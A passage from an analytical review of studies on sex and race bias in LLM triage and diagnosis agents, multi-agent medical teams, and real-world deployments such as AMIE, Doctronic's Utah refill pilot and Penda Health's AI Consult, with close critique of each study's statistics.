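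*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used a language model that imitates triage nurses to look for bias in their decisions at a hospital in Bordeaux. Young and Matthews report that, across more than 150,000 admissions, the model gave the same case a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was presented as female. The estimate depends on how well the model imitates the nurses.

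Young and Matthews consider the bias in the models they tested much larger than that of the Bordeaux nurses, but they compare a ratio, such as DeepSeek's 2.15, with a percentage. The Bordeaux figure is more comparable to the excess of flips against women, which was 1.7% of pairs for Gemini and 4.4% for DeepSeek. By this measure, Gemini's bias is about the same size as the nurses' and DeepSeek's is about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and methods differ, but it gives little reason to think that these models are far worse or far better than people.

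### Studies that find little difference

Some studies find almost no effect. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* tested whether including physical or sexual trauma in descriptions of psychiatric patients distracted from the correct diagnosis. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the right diagnosis and treatment every time. Llama mistook obsessive-compulsive disorder for post-traumatic stress disorder in 37.5% of the relevant cases, and only when the trauma was sexual. For patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and physical trauma, the models rated the correct diagnosis at 6.91 on average, while mental health professionals rated it at 5.75.

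Results for race and sex in triage are less uniform. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did. They also found preferences by sex and race, which Young and Matthews describe as appearing in particular clinical contexts. The paper's earlier version, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), cites a triage study in which adding demographic information did not affect performance. Overall performance could stay the same even if that information changed individual decisions, as long as the effects cancelled out. The small demographic differences in PatientAgentBench are also averages, so they could hide such changes too.

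The studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of decisions. The largest differences concern mental health assessments, which a model can recommend for almost anyone without being clearly wrong. In the trauma study, the models had to give a diagnosis that the case had been written to support, and three of the four made no mistakes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, similarly found that the type and extent of bias changed with the task. One of the models, Qwen, suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients and estimated lower needs for pain medication in women. Pain relief and transfers both leave a lot to judgment, so an audit limited to diagnoses could miss the decisions where unequal care is most likely.

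## Bias in agents that use tools or work in teams

The paired-case audits mostly test one model making one decision. A working agent may call other software, search a database or consult other agents before it decides, and each step can pass on a bias, add one or remove one. Agents in a team can correct each other's mistakes, but only those they don't share. Five copies of the same model probably share most of their biases, so a team of them may be less reliable than designers often expect.

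### Tools in a chest X-ray agent

Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, audited MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model drives the agent by picking a tool, reading its output and then picking another tool or answering. One tool names likely diseases, one outlines organs, one writes a report, and others mark or display parts of the image. If such an agent is right more often for men than for women, its final score doesn't show where the difference arose. DUCX therefore looks for unfairness in three places:

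- The tools themselves. Among the questions on which the agent used a given tool, how much does its accuracy differ between two groups of patients?
- The order of the tools. For each group, DUCX calculates the probability that one tool follows another, then subtracts one group's probabilities from the other's.
- The reasoning. DUCX compares the groups' written answers on a quality score from another language model, the number of hedging words, and the number of mentions of age or sex.

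The study used 2,500 questions from 675 published cases and 2,000 new questions about 400 X-ray examinations in MIMIC-CXR, a related public database. It compared accuracy between men and women, and between patients under 60 and older patients. Because the groups contained different patients, the study doesn't test whether the same case would receive the same care if the patient's sex or age were different.

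The table compares the two age groups on the published cases, using five models to run the agent. The combined score increases with both accuracy and fairness.

| Model | Combined score | Gap in hedging words per answer | Gap in mentions of age or sex per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.6% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.1% | 4.08 | 0.03 |
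| Qwen3 8B | 67.5% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Qwen3-VL's gap of four hedging words stands out, but its uncertainty range is wide (0.15 to 10.8), so a few very long answers may have caused it.

The gaps in accuracy were small. Qwen3 8B, the most accurate model at 69.1%, had a gap of 2.6 percentage points between the age groups. The gap was 2.4 points for Gemini, 2.1 for Qwen3-VL and 1.9 for Ministral. Chance could explain all of these gaps. If 2,500 questions are split evenly between two groups and an agent is equally accurate for both, the observed accuracies will still differ by about 1.5 points on average, and by more when several questions concern the same patient. The gap in error rates was larger, reaching 20.8 points between the age groups for Qwen3-VL, with an uncertainty range from 8.9 to 33.7.

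Accuracy differed most strikingly on questions where an agent used the tool that outlines organs, by as much as 50 percentage points between groups. An overall average can hide such a gap, because if the agent uses the tool on 4% of questions, this adds only two points to the overall gap. But a gap this large can also arise by chance when an agent rarely uses a tool.

The order in which the agents use tools is even harder to interpret. On the MIMIC X-rays, the agents returned to the disease classifier after displaying the image more often for male patients. That might be unfair, or the men's X-rays might have needed a second look. DUCX helps researchers find the step to investigate, but to show that a tool or sequence causes a gap, they would have to make the agent use the same tools in the same order for everyone, or change only the patient's stated age or sex while keeping the same image.

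### Five copies of one model

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did change only the label, and tested whole teams. They used 120 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED in versions that differ by one word, such as "a 47-year-old Black male" and "a 47-year-old White male". Each team consists of five copies of one model. The five models were Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all with downloadable weights. A case goes through these steps:

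1. Five agents each read the same version of the patient and choose a triage level, along with five other decisions, such as whether to order a scan.
2. In two debate rounds, the agents read some of their colleagues' decisions and may change their own.
3. The same model, now in the role of the attending physician, reads the five decisions and makes the final one.

The team then starts over with the other version of the patient, and the researchers compare the two final decisions. They run every combination three times.

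Before any debate, the triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 6.2% of readings for Phi-4 and 10.6% for Mistral, with the other models in between. Each reading is the median of five first answers, so single answers probably differ more often. In most cases where the levels differed, the Black version got the more urgent one, by 99 to 11 for Llama and by 63 to 26 for Phi-4, the most even split of the five models. Omar and colleagues had also found that models recommended urgent care more often for patients described as Black.

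Wang and colleagues don't report a rerun floor, the rate at which answers change when the same case is run again. It can't have been zero, because in one published case the Qwen3 team gave the same White version level 4, then 3, then 4 in three runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured an average floor of 8.7% for another agent, which is about as high as these flip rates. But random flips wouldn't split 99 to 11, so the split is good evidence that the label matters.

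The table shows how the gap changed under each of the four patterns of who reads whom. The gap is how much more urgent the Black version's level was, averaged across the five models. The last column gives the total number of flips in the models' final decisions, out of 1,800 pairs per pattern.

| Pattern | Who reads whom | Gap before debate | Gap in final decision | Black more urgent : White more urgent |
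|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | Everyone reads everyone | 0.046 | 0.047 | 110 : 26 |
| Ring | Each agent reads two neighbors | 0.036 | 0.041 | 108 : 34 |
| Chain | Each agent reads only the one before it | 0.047 | 0.051 | 112 : 20 |
| Hub | One agent reads the other four, who read only that one | 0.047 | 0.037 | 108 : 41 |

The debate did not change the mean gap, which was 0.044 levels over all 20 combinations of model and pattern, both before the agents read each other's answers and in the final decisions. In all 20 combinations, the agents still gave the Black version more urgent care.

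Suppose each of five agents gives the right level, plus a bias that all five share and a random error of its own. Averaging their answers cuts the variance of the random error to a fifth but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Voting also reduces random error. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority of five runs, disagreement between reruns fell by 39%.

Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has some pattern that amplifies its bias, and that the pattern varies by model. The evidence for this is weak. The pattern can't affect the agents' first answers, because they give them before reading each other's. Mistral's gap before debate still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns, and that variation must be chance. After debate, the gap had grown in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and pattern, shrunk in seven and stayed the same in one, which is about what chance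 would produce. If the patterns made no difference and each gap were equally likely to grow or shrink, a given model would have at least one "amplifying" pattern 15 times in 16, and all five models would have one about 72% of the time.

The evidence that the bias persists is much stronger. The final gap favored the Black version in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three, although all the runs use the same 120 cases and so are not independent confirmations. The Hispanic version also received more urgent levels than the White version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version did in 18.

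### From 0.06 levels to patients

Each patient's urgency either changes by a whole level or stays the same. If each flip is one level, an average gap of 0.06 levels means that every 100 pairs contain, on average, six more flips toward higher urgency than toward lower urgency.

The simplest example is Llama in a chain, where the Black version got the more urgent level in 22 of 360 pairs and the White version in none. This gap of 0.061 means that about six in every hundred patients would move up a level if their record said Black instead of White. In an emergency department with 150 similar patients a day, the level of about nine would depend on the recorded race.

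The same average gap can result from more changes in individual patients' urgency levels. Qwen3 agents in a ring had a gap of 0.058, but 28 patients got a more urgent level when labelled Black and seven got one when labelled White. Those are about eight and two patients in a hundred, so the label or chance changed the level for about ten in a hundred.

Across all 20 combinations, the excess of flips in one direction was 4.4 per hundred pairs, the same size as DeepSeek's excess against women in EQUITRIAGE. The importance of a flip depends on the triage levels involved. A move from 3 to 2 can mean getting a bed immediately instead of sitting in the waiting room, while a move from 5 to 4 may change very little.

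### Nearly equal accuracy

On 60 cases with a reference triage level, accuracy barely differed between the Black and White versions, with each model's average distance from that level changing by at most 0.034. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in how much care the models assign, not in their competence.

This test was almost certain to give this result. If 8% of pairs flip by one level, the two average errors can differ by at most 0.08, because each flip changes the distance from the reference by at most one. The test also uses paired cases, so it can't show whether the teams are equally accurate for a hospital's real Black and White patients.

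These models often under-triage. In the shared pool, Llama's final level was less urgent than the reference in 53% of cases and more urgent in only 12%. A more urgent level for the Black version was therefore sometimes closer to the reference, and four of the five models had slightly lower error on the Black versions. This means the White version may be the one that gets the wrong care. Wang and colleagues are right that triage shouldn't depend on the label either way, but making the Black version's level less urgent to match the White one would make some of these decisions less safe.

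### Why no agent can notice the gap

In one of the study's cases, a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a procedure. All five Qwen3 agents chose level 3 for the White version of the patient. For the Black version, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the other agents' answers. The final decisions were unanimous, at level 3 for the White version and level 2 for the Black version.

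Either level is defensible, so a doctor who checked only one record would see agents agreeing on a reasonable answer. The problem appears only when the two records are compared, and no agent receives both. If an agent assigned level 3 to the Black version, its input showed that most of the other agents disagreed, but not that the White version had received level 3.

Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering because the final decision looks like a neutral consensus. They propose a cross-version audit, in which auditors run the entire system once for each version of the patient and compare the final decisions. This applies the paired-case method to a team and needs the same precautions, including reruns of each version.

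Debate can also suppress dissent that is correct on purely medical grounds. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined teams of agents that answered medical questions. An incorrect consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 514 of 10,056 checks.

A gap might also appear during the debate but be absent from the final decision. In a separate test of patients' sex with Qwen3 in the hub pattern, the recommendations for scans changed in ten cases between the first answers and the first debate round, and all ten changes favored the male version. The final decisions showed no measured difference between the sexes. Ten out of ten would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single planned test, but this was an exploratory finding among several decisions and stages.

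### Why instructions and masking failed

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the bias at the final step. In one version they told the attending physician agent to ignore demographics, and in another they removed the patient's race from the text it read. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, and some gaps grew.

Hiding the patient's race from the agent making the final decision came too late to remove the difference between the two versions of a case. If five agents report level 2 for one version and level 3 for the other, an attending physician agent that doesn't know the patient's race will probably still choose 2 and 3. The agents passed on only their decisions, so the final agent had little else to go on. Two of the models were also tested with an added field for their reasons, and the gap remained. In that test, the two versions ended with different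 levels in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 written reasons behind those pairs mentioned race. Reading an agent's explanation is therefore not a reliable way to find this kind of bias.

In some designs, the final agent can influence the team's decision. In *Consistent but Biased* by Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), a simulated surgical team chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs when the chair's instructions were autocratic and in 2% when they were avoidant. Those instructions specified how the chair should decide, but an instruction to ignore race doesn't identify which of the five reported levels is wrong.

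Warning every agent about stereotypes at the start widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, it grew from 0.033 to 0.078. One possible reason is that the warning draws attention to race and makes models more careful with minority patients, which adds to an existing bias toward urgent care for them. The study doesn't test this explanation.

### A team that reads five versions

Wang and colleagues then gave each agent a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and one with no race stated. The agents debated as before, and the final step used the text without race. In the shared pool, the reported gap shrank by 67% to 94%, depending on the model. In the ring, it shrank by 33% to 100%. In the chain, it grew for three of the five models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chain having no point in the debate where all five perspectives come together.

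But these percentages compare the difference, at the end of the debate, between the agent that reads the Black version and the agent that reads the White version with the gap between the final decisions of ordinary teams. They don't compare the team's final decisions for a Black and a White patient. The team always reads all five versions and makes one decision, so changing the patient's label changes nothing that it reads, and any difference in the final decision would be random, as Wang and colleagues say themselves.

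That internal gap mostly measures agreement. When these two agents started on different levels in the shared pool, they ended on the same one in 88% to 98% of runs. Agents that read everybody's answers tend to converge, and the ordinary teams did too. In a published example, the agents given the White, Hispanic and no-race versions started at level 4 and the other two started at level 3, but all five ended at level 3. The internal gap was zero, but this doesn't show whether 3 was the right level.

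The problem with this measure is clearest in the chain. The patient's race couldn't affect the chain's final decision, because the chain also reads all five versions every time, so it would pass a cross-version audit. Yet for Mistral, the internal gap in the chain was 0.138, far above the ordinary team's 0.053, so by this measure the remedy failed badly.

Giving all five agents the text without race is simpler than using five versions and does just as well by the study's own measures. Both methods make the gap zero, with similar accuracy. For Qwen3, the average distance from the reference level was 0.800 with race removed and 0.794 with five versions. For MedGemma, both figures were 0.828.

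Wang and colleagues argue that five versions could still help when the record contains indirect signs of race, such as a neighborhood or a language. They didn't test this situation, where a better remedy is most needed. If the five versions differ only in the stated race, all five agents still read the same neighborhood and may share a bias about it. Someone would have to rewrite the indirect signs as well, without changing the medical facts.

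Comparing people side by side doesn't automatically remove bias either. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), agents compared three people of different ages, genders and races in scenarios such as who should get an organ transplant. The agents' preferences became stronger as each passed its reasoning to the next. The study measured how unevenly the agents divided their probabilities among the three people, so some of the increase could reflect a general rise in confidence rather than more bias. The agents were also comparing different people, while the mixed-version team reads about one patient.

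A less prominent result in *Disparity Laundering* may be more useful. In a team with a member from each of the five model families, all reading the same version of the patient, the gap fell from 0.044 in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decisions. This team also had the lowest error of any in the study. Unlike the 67% to 94% figures, this reduction of about 60% compares paired final decisions. It comes from one team and three runs, so it could partly be luck, and the team still favored the Black version in all three runs.

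### A workflow that looks up cases

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, found some improvement with a different kind of system. They gave DeepSeek V3 ten real emergency cases, each with four racial labels in turn, and had it list ten possible diagnoses, ten times for each label. They checked how high the experts' top three diagnoses ranked, counting a missing diagnosis as rank 11.

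In the workflow, one agent searches the web and drafts a list. A second agent looks up similar cases in a database of real patients with diagnosis lists written by experts. Its instructions tell it to give the database a weight of 90% and the first agent's list 10%. Ten cases with six pairs of racial groups give 60 comparisons:

| Measure | DeepSeek V3 alone | In the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rank between groups | 0.26 | 0.16 |
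| Mean p-value | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Median p-value | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Significant differences | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The average difference fell by 37%, but there was little bias to remove. Xing and Gouliev had chosen DeepSeek V3 because it showed the least bias of the five models they tested on this task. With 60 comparisons at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so we can conclude little from a count of zero or one. An agent that mostly follows a fixed database will also vary less between runs, which shrinks random differences between groups even if the model's bias stays the same.

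The database could also have made the task too easy. It contains the same kind of material as the test, and the paper doesn't report whether the ten test cases were excluded. If they were included, the workflow could have copied the experts' list for every racial version of a case. The study also didn't measure whether agreement with the experts varied by race.

Another team of agents also looks fairer than a single model. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, combined ten small agents with different roles, including some that look up medical sources and some that check safety. Changing the patient's race or gender changed the team's answer in 1.4% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% for a single model with 72 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the models and their access to sources also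 differ. In a related test with Llama models, the team's score varied much less between runs than the single model's, so here too some of the improvement may come from less noise rather than less bias.

### What would reconcile the results

The studies may be consistent with each other. In the teams of identical models, all the agents had read the race label before they reported a decision. But the label couldn't change the contents of the database, though it might have affected which cases the search returned.

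If a share w of the final decision comes from information that doesn't depend on the label, and the rest comes from agents whose answers do, the gap should shrink to 1 − w of its original size. Removing race only at the final step left w close to zero, because the five reported decisions determined the final one. Removing it for every agent makes w equal to 1. If the workflow followed its stated weights, w would be about 0.9 and the gap would shrink by 90%. The reported reduction of 37% is much smaller, but that measure includes random differences, and a model told to use a weight of 90% doesn't apply it arithmetically.

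By the same reasoning, different models might help where copies of one model don't, because their biases may partly cancel. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a similar result for two agents that negotiate over intensive care beds and other hospital resources. One agent follows an ethical framework, and the other is neutral or is told to favor certain groups. Their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. However, the strongest biases in this study came from the instructions, which raises the same problem as the biases written into prompts in simulated consultations.

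Bias may also depend on the task. A list of ten diagnoses can contain the same illnesses for every patient even when the urgency differs. A DeepSeek model had the largest bias against women in EQUITRIAGE, yet DeepSeek V3 had the smallest measured racial bias in the diagnosis lists. Bias by sex and bias by race may work differently, but these results are also a reason not to assume that a model that produces fair diagnosis lists will triage fairly.

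In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), models rated patients for triage whose names suggested different races and genders. Scores didn't differ reliably between groups, and asking a model to reason, imagine a panel or request more information didn't widen the differences. But one model wrote both parts of the imagined panel in a single answer, and the models didn't run any tools. The triage test also had only 12 patient profiles, so an effect on six patients in every hundred would change fewer than one decision.

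Morla and colleagues also correct a mistake in an earlier draft of their paper that could affect other comparisons of several groups. The spread between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. The draft compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two reruns and found a ratio of 2.4, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two.

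A direct test would use the same model and the same cases in four systems: the model alone, the model with a medical database, a team, and a team with the database. The database would have to exclude the test cases. Each system would produce a diagnosis list and a triage level for every version of a patient several times, so that researchers could separate bias from noise. If the database reduces the triage gap both with and without a team, the improvement comes from the outside information. If it only makes the diagnosis lists more similar across versions, the difference between the studies comes from the task. Some versions should change indirect signs of race instead of the label, because deleting the label already solves the easier problem of bias from explicit labels.

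## Studies with real patients, clinicians and lay users

Researchers can't repeat the same encounter with a real patient or change only the patient's sex, so studies outside simulation usually have to compare different people and need many more participants. These studies also place safeguards on the agent, so the results depend partly on who made the final decision. The agent dealt with patients directly in some studies, while in others it advised a clinician, or an untrained person who then decided alone.

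### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with real patients in 2025, after it had done well with actors playing patients. In the study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. AMIE took a history and told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A doctor or nurse practitioner with access to the transcript then saw the patient and made all the decisions. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

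Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out the final diagnosis from the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE's first seven suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, and its first three did in 75%. Its first choice was right in 56%, which is the relevant figure for an agent that has to commit to one diagnosis.

The 90% figure may be slightly too high. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the "correct" answer was the judgment of a clinician who may have already read AMIE's list. If the list influenced the clinician, a wrong suggestion could count as right. AMIE was more accurate in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, but the difference was not significant, and illnesses that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

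Physicians also rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the health record. They could also use AMIE's transcript, so the study can't show how well they would have done without it.

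### What the safety record covers

A physician watched every AMIE conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No conversation had to be stopped, but the supervising physicians added remarks in three cases. They asked one patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a third patient's past operation was still to come.

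Dangerous conversations could still be fairly common even though none of the 100 was stopped. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The clinic's staff had screened out emergencies in advance, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognize a real patient's heart attack and send them to the emergency room.

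Two patients got past the screening because their charts listed a different reason for the visit from the one they wanted to discuss. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, and both left the study. A simulated patient built from a single case file rarely raises a concern that differs from the recorded reason for the visit.

The researchers also changed the agent during the study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but with about 50 patients per version, the study could detect only a large difference. The accuracy figures are averages over both versions.

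AMIE's confidence did not help identify its mistakes, because it rose over the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right. Similarly, the internal probabilities in the follow-up to MIRA barely changed when the patient's story became unreliable. Clinicians therefore had to catch AMIE's errors themselves, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported having had no opportunity to read the transcript or summary before the visit.

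Live supervision by a physician is expensive, and other services use less of it. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand over to nurses. A low rate of harm in any of these services applies to the agent under supervision and might not hold without it.

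### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further toward letting an agent decide. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines through a service from the company Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient picks a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4. Under the plan, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they are sent. The agent then works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician.

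The early results come from the first phase, when a licensed physician reviewed every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent escalated the other 28% to a physician.

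For every 100 requests, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals that the agent would have made. Some of these disagreements may reflect personal preference. But the planned reduction in review would remove the step that caught them, so the agreement rate during the first phase matters more than the absence of harm. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

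Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if no harm occurred in 600 completed renewals, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 200, and a drug that a doctor should have stopped may take months to cause a problem. The figures also don't show whether older patients or people with limited English were as likely as others to get through the questions.

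Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in an earlier Doctronic study, the company's system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five telehealth cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Agreement on the plan is an easier test than agreement on the diagnosis, because many minor illnesses call for the same rest and fluids.

Utah waived legal requirements to allow the pilot, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April, but the experiment has still grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

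### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence on how these models affect patients' health comes from a tool that advises clinicians and doesn't interact with patients. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training rather than a full medical degree, provide most of the care. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit, but the officers make every decision. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red one that the officer must review before continuing.

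In a first study, Penda gave the AI Consult tool to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without it, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked at Penda or OpenAI.

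A more independent team then ran a randomized trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

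Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it warrants caution because the effect changes direction with the adjustment.

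The tool did improve the written record. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI Consult were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Even better care could have improved the main outcome only slightly, because 98% of patients seen without the tool had no treatment failure.

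Six patients died during the trial and 27 were hospitalized. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. Among the analyzed patients, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized. These numbers are too small to establish that the tool is safe in rare emergencies, and Agweyu and colleagues say detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

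### Which advice clinicians followed

One Penda clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without AI Consult she would have sent a child home with a condition that a specialist later confirmed. The trial shows how often clinicians used such warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged both the advice and the officer's response. The published flow chart gives these counts:

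| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, or mostly so | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers fully followed the advice in only 180 (20%) of the 918 cases where it was good, and in 9 (21%) of the 42 cases where it was bad. They rejected 40% of the bad advice outright, compared with 22% of the good advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they acted at least partly on 25 of the 42 bad suggestions. In some of those cases they may have used only the harmless part.

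A clinician in the loop therefore lets some errors through and also fails to act fully on a lot of correct advice. In this trial, the second problem was much more common. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, nearly always because the officers had ignored good advice or followed only part of it.

Korom and colleagues' account of the tool's development suggests why. Clinicians had to click a button to use an early version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda had the tool check the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, its advice came too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians ignored red alerts when there were too many. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.

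The panel reviewed only red alerts, so the 1,000 cases can't show how often AI Consult wrongly gave a green light. Those errors are the hardest for a clinician to catch, since nothing prompts a second look. The tool also reads only the officer's notes, which may look complete even if the officer never asked about a symptom or misunderstood a patient who speaks another language.

### Lay people deciding with a chatbot

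An untrained user is less likely to catch a mistake. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The participants weren't ill, so the study couldn't cause or measure harm from wrong treatment.

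The models did well at identifying relevant conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but the participants' answers included such conditions much less often. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
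| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model made its suggestions, and by at least 34 more between the suggestions and the participant's answer. The control group did better than any chatbot group, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. No group chose the right action in more than 44.2% of cases, and the chatbots made no significant difference. The models alone had chosen correctly in 56.3% of cases.

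The first loss came largely from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

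The second loss occurred when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant conditions. The length of the lists may explain part of the gap with the models' own scores, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition.

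An agent built for consultations might avoid some of this. AMIE asks the questions itself, checks its summary with the patient, and leaves the decision to a clinician. Bean and colleagues tested general chatbots from 2024 that mostly waited for the user to lead. Their participants also had to describe symptoms they had only read about, while real patients can feel theirs. Newer models may do better, but higher exam scores wouldn't be enough to show it, because the three tested models' scores on related exam questions were a poor guide to how well participants did using them.

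Simulated users also predicted real users' results poorly. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. Their results also varied much less, and in 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated users were often not the ones that were hard for people. In ClinDEF, changing the model that played the patient hardly affected the ranking of the agents, but this does not show that the simulated patients behaved like real ones.

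### How many patients a comparison needs

Most of these studies were far too small to show whether an agent is equally accurate for different groups of patients. As an illustration, suppose an agent is right for 90% of one group and 85% of another. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

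n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

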